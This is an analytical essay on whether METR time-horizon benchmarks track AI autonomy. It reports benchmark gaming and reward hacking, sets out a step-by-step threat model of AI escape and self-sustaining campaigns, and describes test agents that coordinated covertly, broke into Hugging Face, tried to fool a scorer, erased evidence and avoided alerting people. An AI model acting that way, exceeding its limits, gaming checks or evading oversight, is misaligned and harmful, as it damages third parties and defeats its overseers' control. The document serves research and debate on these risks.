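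The factors also leave out much of what an agent with its own goals would face. Several concern underspecified tasks, but none measures whether the agent must choose its own goal or whether that goal can ever be completed. A task could score 16 out of 16 even if a person assigned it with a specific result in mind.

Even within the range that METR tested, equal gains in success rate can reflect unequal growth in horizons. With a slope of 0.6, raising success from 50% to 90% takes 3.7 doublings of the horizon, but raising it from 20% to 60% takes only 3.0. If the cleaner group of tasks had made the first gain and the messier group the second, success on both would have risen by 40 points, but horizons on the messier tasks would have gone through about a fifth fewer doublings. At those rates, the ratio of clean-task to messy-task horizons would grow about 3.5-fold over ten doublings of the clean-task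 horizon.

Growth rates differ between some kinds of work. METR estimated that the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled about every 20 months, while time horizons on many software and reasoning benchmarks doubled every two to six months. It found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but a gap of a given size takes much longer to close at a 20-month doubling time. Apart from the driving data, its evidence came from benchmarks, and METR said it did not know whether time horizons on real tasks differ from those on benchmarks by a constant factor or grow at a different rate.

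Training could make models improve faster on well-specified tasks than on messy ones, because developers can automatically reward a model for passing a test but not for doing work that no program can score. Rein said it was an open question how far improvement from this kind of training carries over to messier tasks.

A constant gap is also a poor description of work that needs an ability agents lack altogether. Filan raised this problem with Rein, using the example of AI systems that improve their successors. If that takes five skills, a system with four of them is in a very different position from one with all five, and progress on the four would be little help in predicting when systems will gain the fifth. Rein called this a legitimate concern, but replied that a diverse enough set of tasks should cover a decent share of the necessary skills, so performance on it should correlate with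 performance on tasks that METR had not measured. He would have liked to check this on a set of tasks that differed systematically from the rest, but METR had not done so.

All of this evidence on trends comes from AI models released by early 2025. METR's November 2026 update reported weaker results on judgement, but a lower level at one point in time is compatible with either equal or slower growth. Newer statistical models are designed to estimate the effect of messiness separately for different generations of AI models.

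### What the authors still defend

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues found little evidence of slower progress on the somewhat more realistic tasks they tried. They did not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the full range of work an AI system would need to do to automate a software engineer's job, so their conclusion was narrower than many readings of the paper's chart.

In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that there were not enough data for some analyses of subsets of the tasks. This limitation plausibly applies to the split by messiness. METR had done only the minimum work needed for a sufficiently robust main result, because writing tasks and timing people were both very expensive.

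Rein expected METR to keep using time horizons if it could still estimate them with confidence, but to apply different weightings or multiples for factors such as messiness. A fixed multiple would fit the view that messiness changes the length of time horizons but not how fast they grow. If AI performance improves more slowly on messy work, the multiple would have to grow over time.

Kwa still stood by the long-run trend, which he put at one doubling every six to seven months, and by the 2030 date it implied for a one-month horizon. If METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months holds, that date would be considerably earlier. Kwa gave no date for a one-month horizon on messy work.

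## The view that gradable tasks misjudge open-ended ability

The evidence that AI performance improves as fast on messy work as on clean work comes entirely from tasks that a program could score. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks, so results on even the messier half of such a set may be weak evidence about work where nobody has defined success. Most of the critics' arguments imply that published time horizons are too long, and the argument about training implies that their growth rate is misleading too. Some critics add that benchmarks can make AI systems look weaker than they are.

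### Training on whatever a program can grade

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each task several times, the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 for passing or 0 for failing, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. One common version subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

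For training, developers need tasks that their model can sometimes complete and that can be checked reliably, and benchmark designers need much the same. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that any task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. Some platforms, such as Harbor, are used for both evaluation and training. This overlap can distort results even without cheating, because a test task that the developer has never seen may still closely resemble the training tasks.

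Some AI researchers present the point behind this selection argument as a reason for optimism. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei observes that some tasks, such as Sudoku puzzles, are much easier to check than to solve. His "law" is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train a model to do it. The choice of a new research direction is very hard to check, since success is hard to define and may take years to confirm.

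Kwa concedes much of this. He wrote in his January 2026 note for METR that anything a program can grade can become a training environment. To avoid any overestimate of real-world performance, a set of gradable tasks would therefore have to be more realistic than the AI companies' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve.

The timing of recent progress also fits this view. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 figures, estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, and links the faster growth to spending on reinforcement learning. If growth had sped up only on gradable tasks and stayed at the earlier rate on other work, the ratio between the two horizons would more than triple every year.

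But the timing is weak evidence by itself. Bengio and colleagues reported that scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% during 2025. They described such gains as striking where answers are easy to verify. Scores on checkable questions would rise if the selection argument were right, but they would also rise if ability were improving generally, and someone who had only checkable questions could not tell which explanation was correct.

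A simpler worry is that developers could train for METR's test. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR had published descriptions of the tasks and that only 14 of them covered a crucial range of lengths. A developer could buy or generate similar training material, for example from cybersecurity contests. The post does not show that any developer has done this. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which makes training for the test harder.

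Models may also have memorised some answers. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, identified 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks in the 2025 paper. Of those 35, eleven had public solutions, and another ten consisted of tasks that were public without their solutions. Memorisation could inflate scores on those tasks. METR could fix this by writing new tasks, but the selection argument would still apply, even if the new tasks were kept completely secret.

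### Tasks that depend on other tasks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, asked in *Where's my ten-minute AGI?* (2025) why people still wrote their own emails. Most emails take less than an hour, and the best systems then had time horizons of about an hour. Epoch answered that horizons differ between kinds of work and shrink when people need high reliability, and that real tasks depend on one another and on knowledge that nobody has written down.

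A model can write a fluent reply to an email about a possible job, but it has no information about whether the recipient wants the job or when she is free to talk. To follow up on a conversation, it would also need a record of what the two people discussed. Access to a calendar would show when she is free, but providing the rest might require people to record their conversations routinely, which would raise privacy and security problems.

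Epoch AI makes the same point against the idea that a system able to do every one-second task could run the whole economy. Someone would have to split the work into one-second pieces, and each piece would depend on what happened in the others. If the result was bad, it would be hard to tell which piece caused it.

METR's trial on its own code, in which outsiders took far longer than the maintainers, supports the context argument.

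The argument gives more reason to doubt that agents can replace employees than to doubt that they can act alone. An agent that replaces an employee needs knowledge that is in other people's heads, while one that starts its own project creates much of the relevant context itself. It must still keep track of that context over days or weeks. The agent that Kapoor and colleagues asked to publish an iPhone app failed to find login details they had already given it.

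### Measuring the wrong ability

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Decision-makers want to know what an AI system can do once it is deployed, and Kapoor and colleagues consider accuracy on narrow tasks in a sandbox (a closed test environment) an imperfect proxy for this. For example, a model that always guesses will score better on multiple-choice medical questions than one that admits uncertainty, but it will be worse at helping doctors make decisions. Software tests have a similar weakness. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs by recent agents that had passed the tests.

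Witkin goes much further, concluding that METR's chart shows almost nothing about whether AI systems will soon replace workers or threaten humanity. He points out that no model exceeded 30% success on the messier half of the tasks, and he argues that this should have been METR's main result.

The 30% ceiling depends heavily on task length. Kwa and colleagues reported a 40-point rise in success on messier tasks lasting under an hour, so success on those tasks must have passed 30%. The longer tasks must therefore account for the low ceiling, and models did worse on long tasks whether or not they were messy. The figure also covers only models released by early 2025.

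Witkin also objects to METR's human completion times. METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks and ended up with about three successful attempts per task. It also paid people by the hour, which he thinks rewarded them for being slow. But METR gave everyone who succeeded a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time on the task, and the fastest person got a further bonus of twice that amount. At $100 an hour on a task averaging four hours, the fastest person would earn $900 for three hours' work, while someone who succeeded in five hours would earn $700. Epoch AI had the opposite worry, that people had an incentive to guess quickly or give up and move on to a more profitable task.

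Small, unrepresentative samples make individual horizons uncertain, but the November reanalysis found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time only slightly. A result from SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance software jobs, is more awkward for METR. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, yet Kwa reports that price did not correlate with a model's success rate, and he doesn't know why. Price may be a poor guide to hours. If it is a good guide, human time is a much worse measure of difficulty for AI systems on those jobs than on METR's tasks.

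### How benchmarks understate ability

Evaluators run benchmarks many times, so they cannot spend much on each attempt. Kapoor and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which a team of Claude agents wrote a compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, at a cost of about $20,000. Running METR's 228 tasks eight times each at that price would cost about $36 million. Heavy spending on agents is already normal in some workplaces. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October, at list prices. A benchmark with a small budget may miss what people who spend this much can get from the same model.

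Incidental obstacles lower scores too. An agent may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors), exceeds a limit on requests, or gets stuck on a badly designed button. If a task involves ten websites and each shows a CAPTCHA 5% of the time, an agent that never fails for any other reason will complete only 60% of its attempts.

Whether that 60% is an underestimate depends on what the score is meant to measure. In a small study, a person can solve the CAPTCHA, and the rest of the run then shows what the agent can do with that help. But an agent operating without human direction would have to find its own way past the same CAPTCHA. The lower score may therefore be the better measure of autonomy, even though the higher one is the better measure of the skill under test.

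Averages can also hide abilities that matter for early warning. An agent that completes a task in one attempt out of ten is far below the 50% threshold, yet it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Kapoor and colleagues argue that policymakers need to know this upper bound, because what is possible only under favourable conditions today may soon be widespread. They also warn that a single success is weak evidence of how a typical attempt will go. A low success rate is most worrying when failures have few consequences and the agent or its user can recognise a success.

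Faults in the tasks themselves, such as confusing descriptions or loopholes, can make a capable agent fail or an incapable one pass. In January 2026, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and revised 53, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring was wrong, or the tasks were easy to reward-hack, meaning that an agent could get a high score in an unintended way.

METR also mostly writes tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage in a year or two. That leaves out work that models already do well and work that METR expects to remain beyond them for longer. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

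### What a biased measure can still show

If the effects of missing context and poor construct validity stay roughly constant, they do not change the doubling time, which Epoch AI gave more weight than any one model's time horizon. The selection argument is harder to answer this way because, if it is right, measured horizons will become more inflated as developers train more on gradable tasks.

The main reply is that such training may teach skills that models can use elsewhere. Trinh and colleagues found some transfer between domains when they trained a model to ask better questions, although a program could grade both kinds of task. Data from real work would be more persuasive. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight. Those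 gains amount to 1.7 and 2.1 doublings of the horizon in seven months, assuming the slope of 0.6 that METR considers typical. That is one doubling every three to four months, close to METR's current rate of one every 3.6 months.

That is some evidence for transfer, but OpenAI was measuring its own agents, and much of its research is coding that tests can partly check. Naam uses company data to argue the opposite, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

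Skill at gradable tasks may not transfer to open-ended work. Epoch AI notes that a chart of chess ability would have given computers of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days, and nobody could have used it to predict progress in other work. Chess programs only played chess, though, whereas developers train language models on many kinds of task.

People who doubt the critics also point out that several forecasts of slower progress have failed. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI use probably explained most of the acceleration.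 *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but Kinniment and colleagues' November update still put it at about tenfold a year.

These failures barely weaken the selection argument, because it predicts fast progress on the tasks these measures cover. METR warned that its Anthropic index consists of easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement, though the index could also be too low if automating more research speeds up progress further. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

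### Results that would separate the views

The arguments make different predictions, and evidence for one may say nothing about another.

| Argument | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | On tasks of equal human length, models improve faster where a program can grade the work than where experts must judge it | Both kinds of work improve at the same rate over several generations of models |
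| Context | Agents fail at short pieces of a real project but succeed when someone supplies the background | Supplying the background makes little difference |
| Construct validity | Benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether clients or maintainers accept a model's work | Models with higher scores reliably produce more acceptable work |
| Understatement | Success rises sharply with a larger budget or help with incidental obstacles | Extra money and help change little |

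In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded in May 2026 to METR's estimate that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had a time horizon of about 16 hours. He thought the model's techniques probably worked best in areas such as coding and mathematics, where formal verification applies, so he expected it to complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online work. A score that low would show that a long time horizon on software tasks does not imply broad competence at paid work. Support for the selection argument would also require later models to improve more slowly on the Remote Labor Index than on METR's tasks.

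## The view that dangerous actions are themselves well-specified tasks

Some of the actions people fear most from autonomous AI resemble benchmark tasks more than ordinary work. An agent trying to break into a computer either gets in or doesn't, and it can usually tell which without asking anyone. On this view, weakness at vaguely specified work offers little protection, because an AI system might fail most of the freelance jobs in the Remote Labor Index and still be good at breaking into computers. A time horizon measured on well-specified tasks could therefore be a fair guide to danger even if it says little about employment.

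### Tests that an agent can run for itself

A scenario in which an AI system escapes its developer's control might include these actions:

| Action | Test of success | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access to a machine | A command runs there | Whether anyone noticed |
| Copying files | The copy matches the original | Whether the files are any use |
| Starting another copy of itself | The copy responds | Who will keep paying for the computer |
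| Obtaining funds | The balance goes up | Whether the bank will freeze the account |

None of these tests requires a client or a manager. The agent also needs less of the knowledge that exists only in people's heads, because most of what it needs to know about a computer is stored on the computer.

The critics' argument about training strengthens this view, because a program can grade much of the work in computer security. If agents learned gradable work much faster than ungradable work, they would be able to carry out break-ins well before they could do most office jobs.

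Still, each test covers only the moment when the agent runs it. A login that works may also have set off an alarm.

### Ten steps and a second attempt

Large-scale harm would probably take many such actions in a row. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each of ten steps, and any failure ends the attempt, its chance of finishing is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If it can retry each step once, its chance of completing a step rises to 1 − 0.1², or 99%, and its chance of finishing all ten rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

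This assumes that the agent notices every failure and is free to try again. Let p be the chance of completing a step on one attempt, and r the share of failures that the agent both notices and can retry. With one retry, the chance of completing a step is:

p + (1 − p) × r × p

For ten steps with p = 0.9, the chance of finishing depends heavily on r:

| Failures the agent notices and can retry | One retry per step | Unlimited retries |
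|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% |
| Half | 57% | 58% |
| 90% | 83% | 90% |
| All | 90% | 100% |

Even a weak agent can complete a task if it can notice and retry every failure. An agent with a 50% chance of success at each step would complete ten steps about once in a thousand attempts without retries, but 85% of the time with up to six attempts at each step. If it can't notice or can't retry half of its failures, unlimited retries are barely better than a single retry.

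Three of METR's 16 messiness factors therefore matter far more here than they would in a simple count: whether the agent can check its answer, whether it can return to the starting state, and whether early mistakes are permanent.

The calculation overstates the agent's chance of success because it treats repeated attempts as independent. If the agent fails a step because it lacks the skill, a second attempt will probably fail too. Noticing a failure also helps only if the agent acts on it, and in Trinh and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.6 often did not.

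Running several copies raises the agent's chance of success. If five copies each have an independent 35% chance of completing all ten steps, at least one will succeed 88% of the time. A mistake that stops one copy need not stop the others, unless it alerts a defender who then shuts them out.

### Where agents fail in long security tasks

A low success rate on a ten-step task doesn't show which step is the obstacle. To find out, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed checkpoints inside the four types of simulated security task used in *Beyond End-to-End Success*. In the main type, an agent had to find a generated value, take 2, 8 or 20 more actions, and then use the value to reach the final result.

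The checkpoints showed that in many failed runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had never seen the value it needed to reuse. The final results alone had made it seem bad at reusing what it had found. Shao and colleagues gave it a hint about how to tell two kinds of network service apart. It saw the value in 95.4% of runs with the hint, compared with 65.5% with an equally long message that gave no useful guidance.

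The same hint had the opposite effect on the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. Seeing the value no longer reliably predicted success, and more of the failures came later in the task. Knowing what stops one generation of models may therefore be of little use in predicting what will stop the next.

Shao and colleagues also tested how agents respond to actions with ambiguous outcomes, which complicate the claim that dangerous actions are well specified. A break-in has a clear end point, but along the way an agent may get a reply that could mean either success or failure. It then has to decide whether to check, persist or try something else, and a wrong guess becomes one of the hidden failures that retries cannot fix.

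### Why a lasting loss of control is different

A break-in can be over in hours, but for people to lose control of an AI system, the system would also have to withstand their efforts to regain it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes loss of control as a model going so far beyond its authorised limits that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the results. The institute does not expect this to happen overnight.

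Level 5 on the severity scale in IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* means that control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures no longer work. The paper predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually, with models exerting influence across social, economic and decision-making domains. Influence of that kind doesn't produce a single result that can be checked, such as a working login.

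An agent outside anyone's control would also need to pay for computers every month, or keep finding ones it could use without paying. It would have to choose between spending on more copies of itself and spending on concealment, and judge how much risk each project was worth. Obtaining money once has a clear test of success, but maintaining an income is more like running a business, where it can take weeks to learn whether a decision was good. The agent would have no score for the campaign as a whole, and being discovered could end it.

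If there is a 5% chance each week that someone finds the agent and shuts it down for good, its chance of lasting a year is 0.95⁵², or 7%. Cutting the weekly risk to 1% raises that chance to 59%. Retrying individual steps may reduce the weekly risk, but the agent cannot retry after it is shut down.

Having many copies would make an AI harder to shut down, because a shutdown would have to reach all of them. But copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a single fix might block every copy at once.

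The campaign argument is strongest against scenarios in which an AI system holds power for a long time, and it is much less reassuring about short, destructive acts. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database did not have to keep running for a year to cause serious damage, and the company had no second attempt either.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning, and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

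The agents' assigned tasks were bounded. In ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The instructions stated that agents should use only that flaw and would fail if they used another route. But the benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, which means many agents had an impossible task.

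OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Some had budgets large enough to run for many days. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster of machines.

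Agents had begun to take unsanctioned actions two months earlier, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not access. It tried and failed to break into an internal service to get them. On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file it could not access, and left a note asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used information from the notes to help them reach the internet.

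In both cases the agent had a clear goal that it could not reach by permitted means. METR likewise concluded that impossible tasks led the ExploitGym agents to search widely for ways to cheat. It also noted that agents from other companies have reportedly set up improvised message boards.

### The attack stage by stage

METR's account lets readers ask, for each stage, whether the agents could recognise success, how soon they learned the outcome, and whether they could recover from failure.

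| Stage | Was success clear? | How quick was feedback? | Could the agent try again? | Result by 13 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the flag | Yes | Hours | Yes | Succeeded |
| Judge whether the scorer would accept it | No | None until after submission | No | Guessed wrong |
| Reach the internet | Yes | Almost immediate | Yes | Succeeded |
| Get into Hugging Face | Yes | Usually quick | Yes, until Hugging Face locked the agents out | Succeeded |
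| Find information there about the scorer | Only loosely | Slow, because finding nothing proved little | Yes | Found little of use |
| Replace an impossible target with an easier one | Yes | Quick once tested | Often not | No known success |
| Erase evidence of an earlier shortcut | Not reliably | Poor, because agents could not see the official record | Sometimes | No known success |

The agents did well at the stages with a clear test and quick feedback, as the well-specified view predicts. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July, and about 30 hours later another was running code on the company's servers. The agents did this on a real company's systems, which its defenders had not designed as a test.

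The agents did worst at judging whether they had finished. Within hours of starting to communicate, they worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. They concluded from the ExploitGym paper that a scorer would examine the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have received perfect scores by submitting their flags, though this would have been cheating.

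In much of what followed, including the attack on Hugging Face, the agents were trying to fool or learn about a check that did not exist. Like Bostrom's paperclip maker, they had a bounded goal but were unsure whether they had met it, and some had large budgets left to use on finding out.

This result counts against the idea that poor judgement will make agents harmless. The agents misjudged an unclear criterion for success and took more damaging actions as a result. Better judgement about when their work was done might have kept them out of Hugging Face.

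### Failures that ended one agent and helped the others

Some experiments would have made little sense for an agent working alone. On 9 July, for example, an agent reported that its computing environment had crashed and restarted. Other agents hoped to cause such restarts deliberately, and one volunteered to try it on itself but never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, the others concluded that the failure was permanent and warned one another not to repeat the test.

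The mistake was irreversible for the volunteer, but others in the group had noticed it and could learn from it. In the retry calculation, communication raised r without making any single agent more careful. Coordinating agents assigned recruiters to find agents that had less to lose because they had little budget left.

The agents also created feedback where none existed. An agent stops running when it submits its work, so it normally can't learn how the scorer operates. Several agents arranged for their submissions to send information about the scorer to the agents still running. One of these attempts revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. A lack of feedback can therefore be temporary, particularly for a large group of agents.

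One agent decided against such an experiment shortly before submitting. It reasoned that the experiment would help only in the remaining 5% or so of cases and might have a more than 20% chance of spoiling its own submission. Weighing the odds this way is sensible before an irreversible step, although the agent's figures were guesses.

Agents handled slow, noisy evidence less well. After seeing two large waves of restarts, one agent inferred that they came at regular intervals and persuaded others to speed up their plans before the next one. No wave came at the predicted time. Another agent eventually built an automatic log of restart times.

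METR thinks the group probably reached several milestones that even very long-lived single agents of similar ability would not have reached. A time horizon describes one agent attempting one task, so it would not include that extra ability. METR could not tell how much the coordination helped overall, because the agents never found a general way to get past the scorer during the period METR studied.

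### Whose goals the attack served

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI initially described the models as trying to solve the evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The two descriptions are compatible because the models were pursuing a passing score but ignored the limits the task set on how to get one.

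Unclear instructions do not explain the attack, since agents often wrote that it was outside the scope of their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a compromised account. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours quickly joined the attack. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did so.

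METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting a target program | 25 |
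| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and it warns that the model it used often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. Still, most of the reasons are recognisable subgoals of passing the test. Wanting credentials "in case they help" is also what the instrumental convergence thesis would predict, even though the final goal was bounded and the agents did not need the credentials.

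Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and were looking for something interesting. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical account, told Fortune that the agent seemed to be somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things".

Helping other agents is harder to explain as a subgoal, because an agent that risks its own run so that others can cheat may be giving up the result it was assigned to produce. Some of the volunteers thought their chance of passing was already close to zero, so they were giving up little. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases during training, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents pursue subgoals nobody gave them, but much weaker evidence that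 they adopt new final goals.

### How close this came to a campaign

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Several noticed that their credentials no longer worked, and one mistook the problem for an overloaded server and decided to wait.

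OpenAI was much slower to respond. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had alerted it to suspicious activity by agents in an earlier ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' heavy use of an internal service then caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It did not detect the later activity until 19 July, by which time agents had also compromised more of its own infrastructure.

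The agents often looked for ways around automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. Its scans could have missed stronger examples. Agents can apparently remain active for days without a sophisticated plan to deceive anyone, if the people responsible do not recognise what they are seeing. The weekly risk of discovery in the campaign calculation depends as much on the defenders as on the agent.

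The agents' ability to set priorities was mixed. One coordinator divided the work into several approaches and issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also developed rules for placing tasks on hold and vetoing risky actions, but did not always follow them. One agent went ahead with a high-stakes proposal after giving the others only about 40 seconds to object.

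The incident didn't show whether such a group could support itself, because OpenAI was paying for the agents' computing and they never had to earn an income or find somewhere else to run. The agents in the tests also ran without safeguards that OpenAI applies to its released models, and METR thinks the missing cybersecurity filters would probably have blocked many of their actions. The incident therefore strongly supports the well-specified view about gaining access, but provides little evidence about whether agents could sustain themselves against people actively trying to stop them.

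## Paid and accepted work as a test of autonomy

An agent without a backer like OpenAI could try to support itself by doing work that other people want. Several research groups have studied whether agents can do such work. In these studies, a client, a software maintainer, or an expert standing in for one of them decides whether the work is good enough.

People can reject work for faults that nobody thought to test for. Someone who commissions a bathroom design, for example, does not have to list in advance everything that would make it bad. The score is also easy to interpret, because the client would either pay for the work or not.

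### Freelance projects

Marcus expected Claude Mythos to do badly on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) benchmark. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 240 projects, which professionals had already completed, mostly as freelancers on Upwork. They include architectural plans, product models, animated advertisements, sound effects and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

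An agent receives the written brief and the input files. Three evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The evaluators are trained workers and subject experts, not the original clients, and they spent an average of 11 minutes on each verdict. They agreed 94.4% of the time, which Mazeika and colleagues cite as a sign of reliability, but high agreement is expected when nearly every deliverable fails. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the deliverables would agree about 95% of the time.

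| Results published | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November result comes from a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), which cites the ranking of 10 November. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, has also published a ranking without Fable 5.2, in which Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 21.25%, one project ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%.

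The launch score of 2.5% is therefore out of date, though people still quote it as a measure of what agents can do. Marcus forecast that Mythos would score under 20%. Fable 5 scored within that range in July, but by November a newer Anthropic model had scored twice the 20% limit.

On these scores, agents have improved at work judged by people at least as fast as METR's trend would suggest, contrary to the selection argument that they improve mainly at work a program can grade. The odds of success on the RLI rose about 27-fold between the first and last rows of the table, or about tenfold if Fable 5.2 is left out. METR's trend would imply a rise of about eightfold in the time between those rows. That figure assumes a fixed set of tasks, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, and the slope of 0.6 that METR considers typical, at which each doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

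The comparison is rough, partly because the starting figure rests on six successes. The agents' equipment also improved. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop computer with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent to criticise the work as a demanding client would, because the first tended to overrate its own work. The first agent then revised until the second approved the work or the budget ran out.

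The center says the critic improved results but gives no figure. Scaffolding cannot explain all the differences in results, though, because Fable 5 completed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 completed 20 in the same scaffold in July. Fable 5 had a larger budget, which was meant to offset its higher prices.

Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the early failures to agents that could not check their own work and fix the mistakes, especially when checking meant looking at a building or playing a game. An agent working alone has to do this checking, and the critic shows that a developer can use a second copy of a model, instead of a person, to do some of it.

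### Expert deliverables

Two other benchmarks suggest that low scores on the RLI are due more to the kind of work than to having people judge it.

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, has about 200 tasks from industry experts in occupations that contribute heavily to the economy. Expert reviewers compare the models' results with professionals' work. According to Mazeika and colleagues, models were already near human parity on these tasks, which include writing, web searches and administration. But in the same year, people almost never judged AI work good enough on the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues' own benchmark.

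Kapoor and colleagues note that people commonly report results from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval in which an AI model does the grading, so recent GDPval figures may not show that an expert accepted the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge on the RLI, the judge overrated two newer models by a factor of two to three.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the opposite case, a benchmark with automatic scoring on which agents score low. More than 250 experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. Its 1,490 tasks cover 55 fields, such as manufacturing, law and video production. An agent gets a task description, the input files and a computer with the right software. Scripts and rubrics then compare its output with the expert's.

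For most tasks, the output must first pass a basic check. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would collide with something, even if the rest is accurate. An agent passes a task only if it gets full marks.

The best agent in the June 2026 paper, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, passed 24.0% of the public tasks, and Claude Code with Fable 5 passed 22.0%. No agent passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The paper's results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, and they are probably out of date given how fast RLI scores rose after June.

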